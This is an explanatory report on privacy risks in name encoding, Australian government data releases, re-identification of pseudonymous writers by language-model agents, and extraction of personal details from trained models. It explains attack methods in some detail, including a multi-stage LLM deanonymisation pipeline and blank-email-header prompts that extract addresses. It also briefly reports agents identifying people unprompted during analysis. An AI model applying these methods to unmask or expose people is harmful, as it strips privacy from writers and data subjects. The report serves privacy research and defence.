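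The ABS could even out the bins by grouping names, but this would make matching much less accurate. The Melbourne team calculated that even with bins the size of Jones and Williams combined, nearly 64,000 rare surnames would share one bin. Matching would work well for common names but very badly for the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggested the smaller change of treating Taylor and Williams as the same name before coding, which would create a second bin about as large as Smith's. The thief would then have to work out which of the two large bins was Smith's, but could do so by recognising one Smith from other details.

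A thief searching by sex and birth date alone would find, on average, about 445 matches in a population of 26 million. If the thief also knows which bins "Nerida" and "Quilty" belong to, the search will nearly always end with one row. The 98.39 per cent in the Medicare test therefore measures both the success of linkage and the risk if someone steals the file and the table. In its privacy statement for PLIDA, the Australian Bureau of Statistics describes the 2016 census names as "irreversibly encoded". That is a fair description of a bin number by itself, but linkers always combine bin numbers with other details.

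Whatever makes a code useful for linking also helps an attacker who obtains the same information as the ABS. Using more bins makes linking more accurate but also makes it easier to find a particular person, and using fewer does the opposite. HMAC digests do more to separate linking from finding people, because they are of little use to anyone without the key. But a thief who gets the key can use them in the same way as the ABS.

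### Errors for migrants and Indigenous people

Campbell and colleagues expected lossy encoding to link records less accurately for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and some migrant groups, whose names have more spelling variations and who in some cases move more often. Linkers can recognise a near match between plain names, but encoding usually puts two spellings of a name in unrelated bins unless software corrects them first. The ABS corrects spellings with an index of known names, which is less reliable for rare names. Rare names also carry more privacy risk because fewer people share them.

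*Capacity to Contribute* (2021), a later ABS paper, shows how much depends on this preparation. It examines how well the agency linked the parents of school students to the Person Linkage Spine using coded names and addresses but no birth dates. The agency linked 90.8 per cent of about 1.66 million parents overall, but only 84.6 per cent in the Northern Territory. Half of the records without an acceptable link had more than one possible match, while only 1.2 per cent of all parents matched nobody. Lack of detail was therefore a bigger problem than names that failed to match.

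The ABS made two improvements that matter for these groups. It built a new index that covered more names of non-European origin and made fewer mistakes when converting names to a standard form. It also improved the coding of addresses in Indigenous communities, which gave another 2,700 parents a usable location. In some remote places, dwellings have no street address and records give only the name of the community, which a better name code can't fix. The ABS's *Identification as an Aboriginal and or Torres Strait Islander person* warns that the missing addresses make it harder to link people from one census to the next.

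Some migrant groups have high linkage rates. In 2021 data, 98.1 per cent of refugees and humanitarian entrants linked to the Spine, compared with 94.0 per cent of other migrants, according to *Linkage to the PLIDA Person Linkage Spine* by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government agency. This may be because refugees are more likely to use Medicare and welfare services soon after they arrive, and so to appear in the records behind the Spine. The rates count all links made, including any that were incorrect.

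Linking records by plain names doesn't guarantee equal treatment of ethnic groups either. *The influence of ethnic name characteristics on string similarities* (Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues, 2026) compared different versions of the same people's names in a large population database that recorded ethnicity, using several standard functions that score how alike two spellings are. The same pair of names could get very different scores depending on the function, so the choice of function can affect whose records an agency fails to link. An agency that still has the names can try another function, but once it has deleted them, it has only the corrections it made before coding.

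### Codes and plain names in current practice

Many Australian agencies use a much weaker code, the statistical linkage key SLK-581. The AIHW's *Statistical linkage key 581 cluster* (2021) defines it as the second, third and fifth letters of the surname, two letters of the first name, the full birth date and a character for sex, in that order. Nerida Quilty's key would begin UITER14031971. Agencies typically leave the key unhashed, as Randall and colleagues noted, so anyone who sees hers can read her birth date and five letters of her name.

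A Swiss code combines the sound of a person's names with birth date and sex, then hashes the result. Cancer registries in France and Germany have hashed each detail separately, which allows a frequency attack on surnames. Randall and colleagues proposed a version of the HMAC digests that adapts to each dataset. Their software finds the combinations of details that are strong enough to identify a person and discards redundant ones. In one case with nine fields, this reduced 402 combinations to 41. In tests on hospital and artificial data, the method linked records more accurately than SLK-581.

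Another approach, the Bloom filter, keeps some of the similarity between spellings. It splits a name into pairs of letters and uses hash functions to change certain positions in a row of zeros to ones. "Sarah" and "Sahra" share three of their four letter pairs, so their codes have many ones in the same positions. Schnell, in *Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage in the context of a National Statistics Institute*, calculated a similarity of 0.75 for the plain names and 0.77 for the coded ones. Researchers have exploited these patterns to recover names from several versions of the filter, but Schnell pointed out that nobody had reported a successful attack on filters that also used a salt. The codes can also mislead linkers. Culnane and colleagues found that, with a common choice of settings, "Kolin" and "Wendly" scored 0.74 although they have no letter pairs in common.

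ONS staff worked around the need for exact matches by hashing many fragments of each detail, such as the first four letters of a name. Shipsey and Plachta listed 18 versions of the first name, 9 of the middle name and 17 of the surname, which would make 2,754 combinations for names alone. The team condensed these into 44 matching rules. Every organisation that supplied data had to clean and hash it in the same way, and staff couldn't inspect doubtful matches by eye. Hashing didn't reduce the security the data needed. Shipsey and Plachta concluded that agencies should link plain names whenever they can.

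Schnell went further and argued that a statistics office has little reason to code names for its internal linking. He considered insider attacks implausible, because offices monitor their staff and punish misuse severely, and he knew of no publicly described case. He thought outsiders would gain little money from the data and would find easier targets than the codes. Plain names also always link better, especially when records contain errors and someone has to make a judgement.

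He is right that coding has a definite drawback, but his case for discounting the threat is weaker. Insiders who look up a neighbour may never be caught, so a lack of published cases is poor evidence that it doesn't happen. Attackers may also want something other than money. Culnane and colleagues gave the example of the breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, blamed on China, which exposed information that people had provided to get security clearances. Coding can limit the damage if a thief gets the linking files without the keys, but it does little if the thief gets both or finds a copy of the original names elsewhere.

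The ABS has since moved towards Schnell's position for PLIDA, where linkers have worked with original identifiers since July 2025. Some of the codes may have been reversible by design even before then, since the ABS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* (2025) refers to staff doing "hashing/unhashing" when required. Later in 2025, the agency first used Splink, a probabilistic linking tool, to build the Spine. The ABS's *Person Linkage Spine* (2025) reports that this made processing much more efficient and that link quality stayed about the same.

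## Identifying people from the data that remain

Linkage codes hide names, but the other details in a record can still identify people. Culnane and colleagues had already shown this with another set of government records when they warned the ABS about it.

### The Medicare release of 2016

On 1 August 2016, the federal Department of Health put the medical bills of one in ten Australians on a public website, hoping the data would help medical researchers. The files had about 3 billion lines and covered almost every service these people had claimed through Medicare since 1984, and their subsidised prescriptions since 2003. The department left out names and addresses. Each patient's record had a coded number, sex, year of birth and region, followed by a dated list of treatments and their costs.

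The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which enforces privacy law, listed the department's other precautions in *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (2018). The department merged the states and territories into four regions, removed patients aged over 100 and very rare treatments, and moved dates by up to 14 days in either direction. It also coded the numbers that identify doctors and other providers.

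The provider codes failed within weeks. The department had explained on its website that it used the original number as the seed for a pseudorandom number generator, then mixed the result with part of the original number. Such a generator's output looks random but depends entirely on the seed, so the method had no secret key, only some details that the department had left out of its description. *Understanding the maths is crucial for protecting privacy* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2016) explains how the team guessed those details, checked the guess against the data and recovered every provider number. The part of a provider number that identifies the person has only three to six digits, so anyone who knows the procedure can try them all, as with hashed surnames. Giving each provider a randomly chosen number would have avoided the problem.

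The team never decoded the patient numbers, but they didn't need to.

### Matching patients to public facts

*Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) describes a search for patients using only the uncoded columns. Teague looked for herself first. The sample contained 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Of these, 59 had given birth in the two years when she had children in Australia, and 23 of those were in her home state. None matched her children's exact birthdays, even allowing for the shifted dates, so she was not in the sample. If she had been, the sort of facts found on a typical Wikipedia page would have been enough to find her medical history.

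More than 55,000 women in the sample had a unique combination of birth year and childbirth dates. The team calculated that moving dates by up to 28 days would still leave 30,000 of them unique, and that moving dates by up to 90 days would leave more than 9,000 unique while ruining the data for many studies of pregnancy. The actual protection was probably weaker because, according to the OAIC, the department moved all of one patient's dates by the same amount, which left the number of days between them unchanged. Someone who knows two children's birthdays also knows the gap between them, which the team did not use in its count.

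The team then read news stories and online biographies of well-known mothers, footballers and politicians, and used the details to run 43 searches. Seven produced a unique match. The sample covered one in ten Australians, so about four of the 43 people should have been in it, and the team estimated that three or four of the matches were correct. The other matched records would belong to people who happened to resemble the targets.

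Such coincidences can be convincing. The team found a man of the right age who had been tested for tuberculosis at about the time a senator was diagnosed with it, and because the disease is so rare in Australia, they were fairly confident he was the senator. Separate statistics on the whole population then showed that four people in that age range had taken the test in the same state at that time, and the match turned out to be false. The same statistics also showed that 4,919 treatments in the sample were each the only one of its kind for its state and age group in that month and the months either side. Anybody who knew that a person had received one of those treatments could be certain which record was theirs.

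Four of the seven matches relied on a single operation and the patient's sex, birth year and state. The news story about Nerida Quilty supplies all of these details, since it gives her age and town and dates her hip operation to about 9 February 2026. If a government published a similar sample for that year and she was in it, a reader of the story could look for a woman born in 1971 who had hip surgery within two weeks of that date.

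Companies could do this on a larger scale with records they already hold. Of the 2.1 million patients with bills in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a yearly total of Medicare benefits that nobody else in the sample shared. A health insurer could add up each customer's claims and compare the totals with those in the data, and nobody outside the company would know.

### What the government did

The Department of Health took the files down on 8 September 2016, the day it learned about the provider codes. By then the files had been downloaded about 1,500 times, and the department couldn't recall those copies. According to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), the health minister acknowledged that doctors could be identified but reportedly said, "No patient information has been compromised".

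Later that month, the government announced that it would make re-identifying published data a crime, and that the law would apply from the date of the announcement. A spokesperson said legitimate research could continue, but the bill exempted only government bodies and others whom the minister chose. Culnane and colleagues objected that the bill would punish people who report flaws, while agencies that published badly protected data would face no criminal penalty. The Senate committee split evenly over the bill, and it never became law. The Melbourne team later re-identified people in a second dataset, published by the Victorian government.

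The Information Commissioner finished investigating in March 2018 and found that the department had disclosed providers' personal information and had taken too little care in preparing the files. The Commissioner also concluded that patients were not "reasonably identifiable", because identifying one took extensive work, the risk to any given patient was extremely low, and a match was hard to confirm.

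That fairly describes the average patient, but some patients were at greater risk than others. A person whose operations make the news is much easier to find than one whose medical history nobody has written about. The conclusion also depends on how much work a search takes, and the Melbourne team thought that anyone with the skills of a computing graduate could do it.

The method dated from the mid-1990s, and since 2005 the government had used it to supply prescription records to approved researchers, without incident. The researchers had to apply separately for each use and follow rules on storage and destruction. Fewer than 20 clients had access in 2016. The ABS had reviewed this arrangement in 2013 and found minimal risk. The department relied on that review when it put the much larger Medicare files on the open web.

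In their 2018 advice, Culnane and colleagues said the same techniques might have been adequate in a secure research environment, where only a few vetted people could attack a weak code and they would lose their access if they did. Once the data are online, anyone can attack the code for as long as copies exist. The ABS methods in earlier sections also depend on restricted access, so an AI developer that copies the coding and the blurred dates but publishes the result loses much of the protection, which comes from the DataLab. The department eventually accepted Culnane and colleagues' point. In the OAIC's *Undertaking to the Australian Information Commissioner* (2018), it promised to treat any future release of this kind as a high privacy risk and to consider trusted recipients or secure environments instead.

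### From tables to prose

The Medicare files were organised in columns, so a few database queries could search the records of millions of people. Prose used to be safer because somebody had to read it to identify anyone. When AOL released its users' search histories in 2006, tracing a person meant piecing together clues from hundreds of queries by hand. The film ratings that Netflix published were already in a table, but researchers still had to design an algorithm to match users to named reviewers on another site.

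Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated both cases with AI agents, which are language models that can carry out several steps alone, such as running programs or searching the web. In the Netflix test, an agent received a few of one user's ratings, with errors added, and had to find that user among 1,000. Given only two ratings, the better agent succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 per cent for the original algorithm, or 60.2 per cent with a more generous allowance for wrong dates. An agent built on a different model succeeded 53.3 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the algorithm, so the advantage depended on the model. Both agents worked from plain instructions, so nobody had to design a matching method for them.

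For AOL, the team picked 40 search histories from about 1.6 million, choosing ones with recurring places, jobs or interests and excluding any in which users had searched for their own names. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public sources. Because the team chose promising cases, this one-in-four rate is not an estimate for AOL users in general. In a separate experiment with invented data, agents sometimes identified a person when asked only to analyse the records, and one model did so in 16 of 20 cases.

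### How language models identify authors

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested the same ability on people's online posts. Their sample was 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, whose biographies linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames, personal web addresses and anything else that would lead directly to the person in a search. It kept indirect identifiers such as employers, universities, cities and hobbies. An agent with web access then tried to identify each person.

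The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67 per cent. It named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for almost all the others, so 90 per cent of its answers were right. Each attempt cost between US$1 and US$4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might need hours.

The team could not tell from this how much of the success came from the model and how much from the search engine. They therefore built a second version that compares two fixed collections of profiles in four stages:

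1. **Extract.** A language model reads everything a person has posted and lists the facts that might help to identify them.
2. **Search.** Software turns each list into a series of numbers, called an embedding, so that lists with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks out the candidates whose numbers are closest.
3. **Reason.** A language model compares the person with the shortlist and chooses the best match, or none.
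4. **Calibrate.** The model rates its confidence, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen level. A higher level means fewer mistakes but also fewer people found.

Suppose Nerida also posts on a farming forum under the name saltbush71. Over several years she mentions treating cattle, living in a town with one pub, and waiting for a new hip. The first stage would collect these remarks into one list. The second might put the news story about her among the hundred closest texts, and the third would select it because the vet in the story had just had a hip operation. The attacker would then have a name for everything saltbush71 wrote, including posts about money or family that Nerida would never have published under her own name.

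Lermen and colleagues measured each stage by searching for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They compared their method with an adaptation of the Netflix algorithm. Recall is the share of people a method finds.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix algorithm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
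| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The rise from 0.1 to 45.1 per cent somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the old method was never meant for this task. It compares fixed attributes, such as cities and programming languages, and most of what identifies a person in prose doesn't fit a fixed list. The rise from 4.4 to 45.1 per cent is better evidence, because both figures come from the same extracted facts and the higher one results from adding a model that reads the shortlist and reasons about it.

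Recall at 90 per cent precision fell only gradually as the number of candidates grew, from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 to 55.2 per cent with 89,000. Extending the trend to a million candidates gives about 45 per cent, although nobody has tested that.

The method did far worse on people who had revealed less. In one experiment, the team split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and several specialist ones, then tried to match the two sets using only opinions about films. Recall was 2.8 per cent at 99 per cent precision. At 90 per cent precision, the method found 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The web-searching agent identified only nine of 36 people who had asked for career advice on Reddit, probably because many of the posts were about software jobs in general.

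These experiments all used people whose identities or accounts the researchers already knew. The interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025 were a more realistic target. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, 125 of them scientists, how they used AI at work, and the company had removed some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reports that widely available models linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular publications, which in some cases left only one possible interviewee. Li informed Anthropic. Lermen and colleagues then tried 33 interviews in which scientists had discussed their past research, and judged that their agent had identified nine of the scientists. Two more of its answers contradicted the transcripts. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves because Anthropic has not released the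 names.

### How far the results apply to other people

The 67 per cent figure comes from people who had published a link to their real names. They had no reason to be careful about what else they posted, and all of them had a professional profile for the agent to find. Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that most pseudonymous writers are harder to identify. They argued that their recall figure may therefore be too high, but that an attacker should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary people than about the people in the study.

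Even if that is true, the names an attacker gets would be less reliable. If the 338 users were more guarded, and the agent identified 23 of them instead of 226 but still made 25 mistakes, more than half of its answers would be wrong. The attacker could demand higher confidence but would find fewer people. The team estimated from its Reddit data that even if only one in 10,000 of the people an attacker looked for had a matching account, a version of the method could find about 9 per cent of those who did, at 90 per cent precision.

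A later study, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), gives a better idea of the risk to an ordinary professional because it covered all 1,250 Anthropic interviews, including those with people who had never published anything. In the first pass, the agent was confident about 124 of them, but in 60 of these cases it had only found the dataset itself online. Wen and Li repeated the runs to weed out chance results, which left 43 unconfirmed matches, or 3.4 per cent. The rate was higher among scientists than among other workers. Anonymised court decisions have been harder still to match to people. Lermen and colleagues cited a study in which even the best models struggled to do so.

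Nobody could check the matches in the real interviews, so Wen and Li also used a language model to write 822 artificial ones from public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. The five best models each identified 47 to 48 per cent of these people. On average, all the models tested gave confident and correct answers for 51 per cent of professors but only 6 per cent of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are all online and together point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

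The models' confidence ratings were also a good guide to which names were correct. For the six strongest attacking models, between 18 and 45 per cent of the proposed names were right, but among those marked as high confidence, the figure was between 89 and 97 per cent. An attacker with thousands of transcripts could therefore use the ratings to pick out the matches most likely to be right. A wrong match can also do harm, because it attaches somebody's private remarks to a stranger.

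### Rewriting text to hide indirect identifiers

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their artificial interviews, each of which at least one model had already identified. They averaged the results over 12 attackers, some of them weak, so the strongest attacker's results also matter.

| Change to the text | Identified, average attacker | Identified, strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
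| Names and similar details masked | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Risky passages removed | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| True details replaced by false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking was the least effective method, although it is the usual precaution when companies and researchers release large collections of text. The software looks for set categories such as people, places and dates. A job, a project and the number of years someone spent on it can together identify a person, but none of them falls into these categories. The researchers trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find the phrases that had made people identifiable. Removing the phrases it marked protected people much better than masking did, and took out only 2.6 per cent of the characters.

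Adding false details worked about as well on average, but some attackers noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. It also fills the text with untrue statements, which is a serious defect in data meant for research or model training.

Telling the attacking model to respect privacy lowered the average further, to 21.6 per cent. That could help a company that runs a chatbot, but it does not protect the owner of the text, because an attacker can leave the instruction out. In 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already come across the name while searching.

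*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a more thorough rewriting method called AURA. A model with web search first looks for details in the document that could lead to the person, instead of relying on a standard list. AURA masks those passages, and a model drafts several vaguer replacements for them. Other models then try to infer personal details from each draft and check how much useful content it has lost. AURA keeps the draft that reveals the least or, if drafts tie, the one that has lost the least useful content. Applied to Nerida's news story, this method might produce "A country vet in her fifties was back at work a few weeks after surgery."

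The researchers tried this on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that agents had identified. Depending on the attacker, 26 to 40 were still identifiable after standard masking, 10 to 12 after an earlier rewriting tool, and 0 to 7 after the best versions of AURA. Masking kept 96 per cent of the information the researchers wanted to preserve, the earlier tool kept 66 per cent, and those versions of AURA kept 72 to 76 per cent. A method that adds random noise to the wording stopped every attack at its strictest setting, but kept none of that information.

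This is the best result so far for readable text, but it comes with no guarantee. Li and colleagues could test AURA only against the attackers of 2026. As with the Medicare files, the text stays the same after release while search tools improve and more facts about people go online. A quarter or more of the useful detail is also a lot to lose. If a corpus is meant to teach a model about the world, much of what AURA blurs, such as who does what and where, is information the model should learn.

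### A corpus with every name removed

If a developer removed every name from its training corpus without error, Nerida's sentence would begin "Carrow Creek's only vet turned 55 on Saturday". Anyone with the file could paste those words into a search engine and, if the news site still had the story online, read her name there. Removing names from text copied from public pages hides little while the original is still online.

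Re-identification matters more for text that was never public, or that people wrote under false names, such as forum posts, support emails and conversations with chatbots. People also say things there that they would not put their names to. The results above suggest that somebody holding such a collection could identify many of the writers, especially those who wrote a lot or have an unusual job. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, and the 3.4 per cent rate that Wen and Li found among professionals, each person identified would cost very roughly US$30 to US$120. A stalker or blackmailer with a few writers in mind could easily afford that, though it would be too expensive for someone who was merely curious about a whole corpus.

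The ABS scheme separates columns, so it does not directly solve this problem. In the news story, "only vet" both identifies Nerida and gives her occupation, so no one could store the identifying detail and the occupation separately.

Restricting access carries over better. The three attackers from the start of this report would all have to get hold of the corpus before they could use these methods, and access restrictions could stop a thief or an insider at that point. A developer that publishes its corpus gives up that protection for good, as the Department of Health did. Working offline, as researchers do in the DataLab, also helps, but less than it used to, because a capable language model has already learned a good deal of what is on the internet. Wen and Li found that three models with no web access still identified the person described in 15 to 28 per cent of the artificial interviews.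 Those interviews described people with a public presence, so the rate for others would be lower.

In all of these attacks, the attacker already has the text. A chatbot user who has never seen the corpus would first have to get the text out of the model.

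## What trained models reveal about people in their training data

Researchers can't search a model's parameters for text, so they find out what it has memorised by prompting it and reading the output. In the most common test, they give the model a passage from the training corpus, cut off just before a personal detail, and check whether it completes the passage exactly.

Suppose a page in the corpus reads "To reach Carrow Creek's vet, Nerida Quilty, write to quilty@carrowvet.example". The tester enters everything before the address. Software then repeatedly adds the model's most probable next token until the output is long enough to contain an address. This procedure, called greedy decoding, gives the same output every time, so other researchers can repeat the test. If the output reproduces Nerida's address exactly, the model counts as having memorised it.

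A stranger would be more likely to enter only her name, as in "The email of Nerida Quilty is". Someone who didn't care whose addresses they got might ask for a list. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, test these prompts separately, because a model that can complete the original page may produce nothing useful from a name alone.

Tests that require exact completion can miss data that an attacker could get. An address with one wrong letter fails, though a reader might easily correct it. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) warns that such tests can create "an illusion of no extractable memory". Chatbots also usually choose tokens partly at random, and users can ask again. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Suppose Nerida's address takes five tokens and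 the model gives each correct one a probability of 1 in 4. Then q is (1/4)^5, or about 1 in 1,000. Greedy decoding would fail if another token were more probable at any step, but an attacker would have an even chance of getting the address within about 710 attempts.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to a small model after extra training on company emails. Of 3,000 email addresses, 213 had at least an even chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts. A diffusion language model fills in blanks throughout a passage instead of writing from left to right, and for one of the same size the figure was 16.

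### Completing email addresses and phone numbers

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran the exact-completion test on 483 identifiers they had checked by hand, all from the Pile, a public corpus of 383 billion tokens. They tested six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the Pile, and gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each identifier.

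| Identifier | Completed by the smallest model (160 million parameters) | Completed by the largest model (6.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP address (identifies a device on the internet) | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| US or Canadian phone number | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| The same with the +1 country code | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| All 483 | 2.7% | 13.6% |

The largest model's percentages correspond to 66 identifiers, and only six of these are phone numbers, too few to show how hard phone numbers are to extract in general. The models also produced the right area code about five times as often as the full phone number, and an area code can reveal roughly where someone lives.

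The test shows what a model has retained, but it isn't a realistic attack, because anyone who has the text leading up to an address can usually read the address too. A chatbot user who has never seen the corpus needs a prompt that doesn't depend on having that text.

### Real addresses from blank email headers

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, found such a prompt for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J was also trained on the Pile, which includes emails from Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. The team entered an email header with lines such as "From:", "To:" and "Subject:" left blank, and had the model continue the text 5,000 times. They used four versions of the header and chose each token at random from the 40 most probable. The outputs contained an average of 374 distinct email addresses that appear in the Enron emails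 per run, over three runs.

Knowing the training data helped only a little in extracting email addresses. GPT-J produced 413 real addresses per run when prompted with the first twelve words of real Enron emails instead of a blank header. The change had a larger effect on phone numbers, which rose from 76 to 180. A blank header probably works well because it looks like the start of the emails in the corpus.

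Each run of GPT-J with blank headers produced nearly 5,000 distinct email addresses, but only 7.5 per cent of them were in the Enron emails. The share of real addresses may be higher, because the team didn't check the rest of the Pile. Given prompts such as "please send an email to", a smaller model, GPT-Neo, produced 1,632 distinct addresses per run, of which only 27 (1.7 per cent) matched. Counting everything that looks like an address would therefore greatly exaggerate how much real data a model reveals.

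### Memorised or guessed

A model may produce a person's real email address by guessing. Many Gmail addresses are made up of a first and last name, so a model that has learned this pattern can write a correct address for someone who isn't in its training data. Luo and colleagues argue that most reported leaks of personal data are guesses of this kind, helped by hints in the prompt.

They measure how strongly a prompt hints at the answer by finding the longest run of consecutive characters the two share, ignoring case, spaces and punctuation, and dividing its length by the length of the answer. For an email address, they score the parts before and after the @ separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by length.

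For example, the prompt "To reach Carrow Creek's vet, Nerida Quilty, write to" contains all six letters of "quilty" and the first six of the nine letters in "carrowvet", an overlap of 12 letters out of 15, or 0.8. With the prompt "To book an appointment, write to", the longest shared runs are one letter for "quilty" and two for "carrowvet", so the overlap is 3 out of 15, or 0.2. Some overlap is almost unavoidable, because most prompts contain a few of the same letters.

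The researchers tested three models in 32 languages, using a public collection of web pages that the models had trained on. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the ones it got wrong. When the team counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers came from prompts that already contained a fax number differing by one or two digits.

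A further test used 16,826 examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the model reconstructed these addresses about as often as those it had trained on. This is the strongest evidence that the model was guessing, because it could not have memorised the new addresses.

Prompts that gave a name, sometimes with another detail, produced the right email address even less often, in only 0.06 per cent of cases. About four in five of the correct addresses were at Gmail, and they closely matched the owners' names. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that most of the correct addresses in some of its tests did not come from verbatim memorisation. The success rate in that paper was also low, unless the name and the address often appeared together in the training data.

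Overlap cannot explain the GPT-J result, though, because a blank header contains nobody's name. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 26.9 per cent of the addresses that appeared at least 50 times in the corpus, and 0.2 per cent of those that appeared once. This suggests that the model memorised the frequent addresses, because if it were mainly guessing, by combining common names with "@enron.com", how often an address appeared would matter little.

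Requests for a list worked much less well in the test by Luo and colleagues. Their largest model wrote 140 real email addresses in about 640,000 replies, and some of the output was general contact details such as "info@" addresses. The corpora probably account for much of this difference. The Enron emails repeat the same staff addresses in a standard layout, and a blank header reproduces that layout. A plain request for addresses doesn't point a model trained on web pages in many languages to any particular group of documents.

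The overlap test also can't distinguish memorisation from guessing when a prompt hints at an address that the model has memorised. Such cases are poor proof of memorisation, but excluding them doesn't show that the model guessed. When the team repeated the exact-completion test with GPT-J on Enron, the model completed 333 addresses, with an average overlap of 0.77, against 0.55 for those it missed. The prompts clearly helped, but the gap was smaller than in the multilingual models.

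Luo, Yu and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. Their diffusion model gave higher probabilities to passages from its training emails than to those from emails outside the training set, which suggests it had retained something specific. However, the outside emails came from a spam collection, so part of the difference may reflect a different writing style.

Subramani and colleagues did not control for hints, so the 13.6 per cent in their test probably includes some guesses. The near-zero figure is a fair estimate for ordinary addresses scattered across a large web corpus, but it is too low for details that appear many times in a corpus.

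### Whether a correct guess does less harm

Makhlouf and colleagues count every real address as a leak, since "either way a real person's contact detail is exposed". Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, takes a similar view of the European Union's privacy law. He defines a link between a person and a fact as personal data if someone could reasonably recover it from the model and identify the person. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) showed that language models could infer personal attributes from people's writing almost as well as humans could, without having memorised anything about the writers. If a scammer writes to Nerida at the right address, it doesn't matter to her whether the model had memorised it.

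The difference between memorising an address and guessing it matters for preventing the next leak. Removing Nerida's page from the corpus before training can stop a model from memorising her address, but it won't stop a model from guessing one that follows a common pattern. A guess is less useful to an attacker who can't tell which outputs are right, but this is only a small obstacle with email, because the attacker can write to every address and see which messages bounce.

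Other facts are much harder to guess. Nothing in Nerida's name suggests that she has had a hip operation. If a model outputs this without being given the news story, it has either memorised the fact or made up a claim that happens to be true. Made-up medical claims about a named person will usually be false, which does a different kind of harm. Tests with few hints are therefore most important for health, money and family matters. But the studies above mostly cover email addresses and phone numbers, because software can recognise these by their format and check them against a corpus. The low success rates in these studies don't show that a model has memorised equally little about people's illnesses.

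### Repetition, model size and prompts

Repetition had a very large effect in the tests by Makhlouf and colleagues. They pooled 63 runs on seven models and counted how many of the real Enron details appeared in at least one reply.

| Times the detail occurs in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2 to 5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6 to 13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
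| 14 to about 50 | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| About 50 or more | 26.9% | 26.3% |

Some of the rare phone numbers may be lucky guesses. A large company's numbers often share their first six digits, which leaves only 10,000 possibilities for the last four.

Repeated details may differ from rare ones in other ways, so these figures alone don't prove that repetition causes memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by inserting invented biographies and other texts into a training corpus, choosing at random which ones appeared once, 4 times and so on up to 256 times. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. A password that appeared once was easier to extract from a model trained on a small corpus than from one trained on a large corpus. Models could also forget details that appeared only early in training.

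The researchers recommend using a larger corpus and putting sensitive data near the start. This should lower the risk for each detail. However, a developer has to find the sensitive data before moving it, and a larger corpus usually includes more people. Nerida's news story is a small risk if one local site published it once, but her work address is a larger risk if it appears at the bottom of 200 pages on her clinic's website. Developers often remove duplicate pages, but 200 different pages with the same footer could all stay in the corpus.

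Larger models memorise more when the training data stay the same. With blank headers, Pythia models of 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters produced 6, 88 and 263 real addresses per run, respectively. The largest is about nine times the size of the smallest but produced more than 40 times as many addresses. But size is a poor guide to memorisation when models are trained on different corpora. The 13-billion-parameter model in the multilingual tests completed a far smaller share of email addresses than the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

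When Subramani and colleagues shortened their prompts from 80 tokens to 40, 20 and 10, the outputs also became less like the real identifiers. With 10 tokens, the largest Pythia model still had an average similarity of 0.34, where 1 is an exact match. An email address with the wrong name at gmail.com can score higher than that, so the score is a poor measure of whether anyone could reach the right person.

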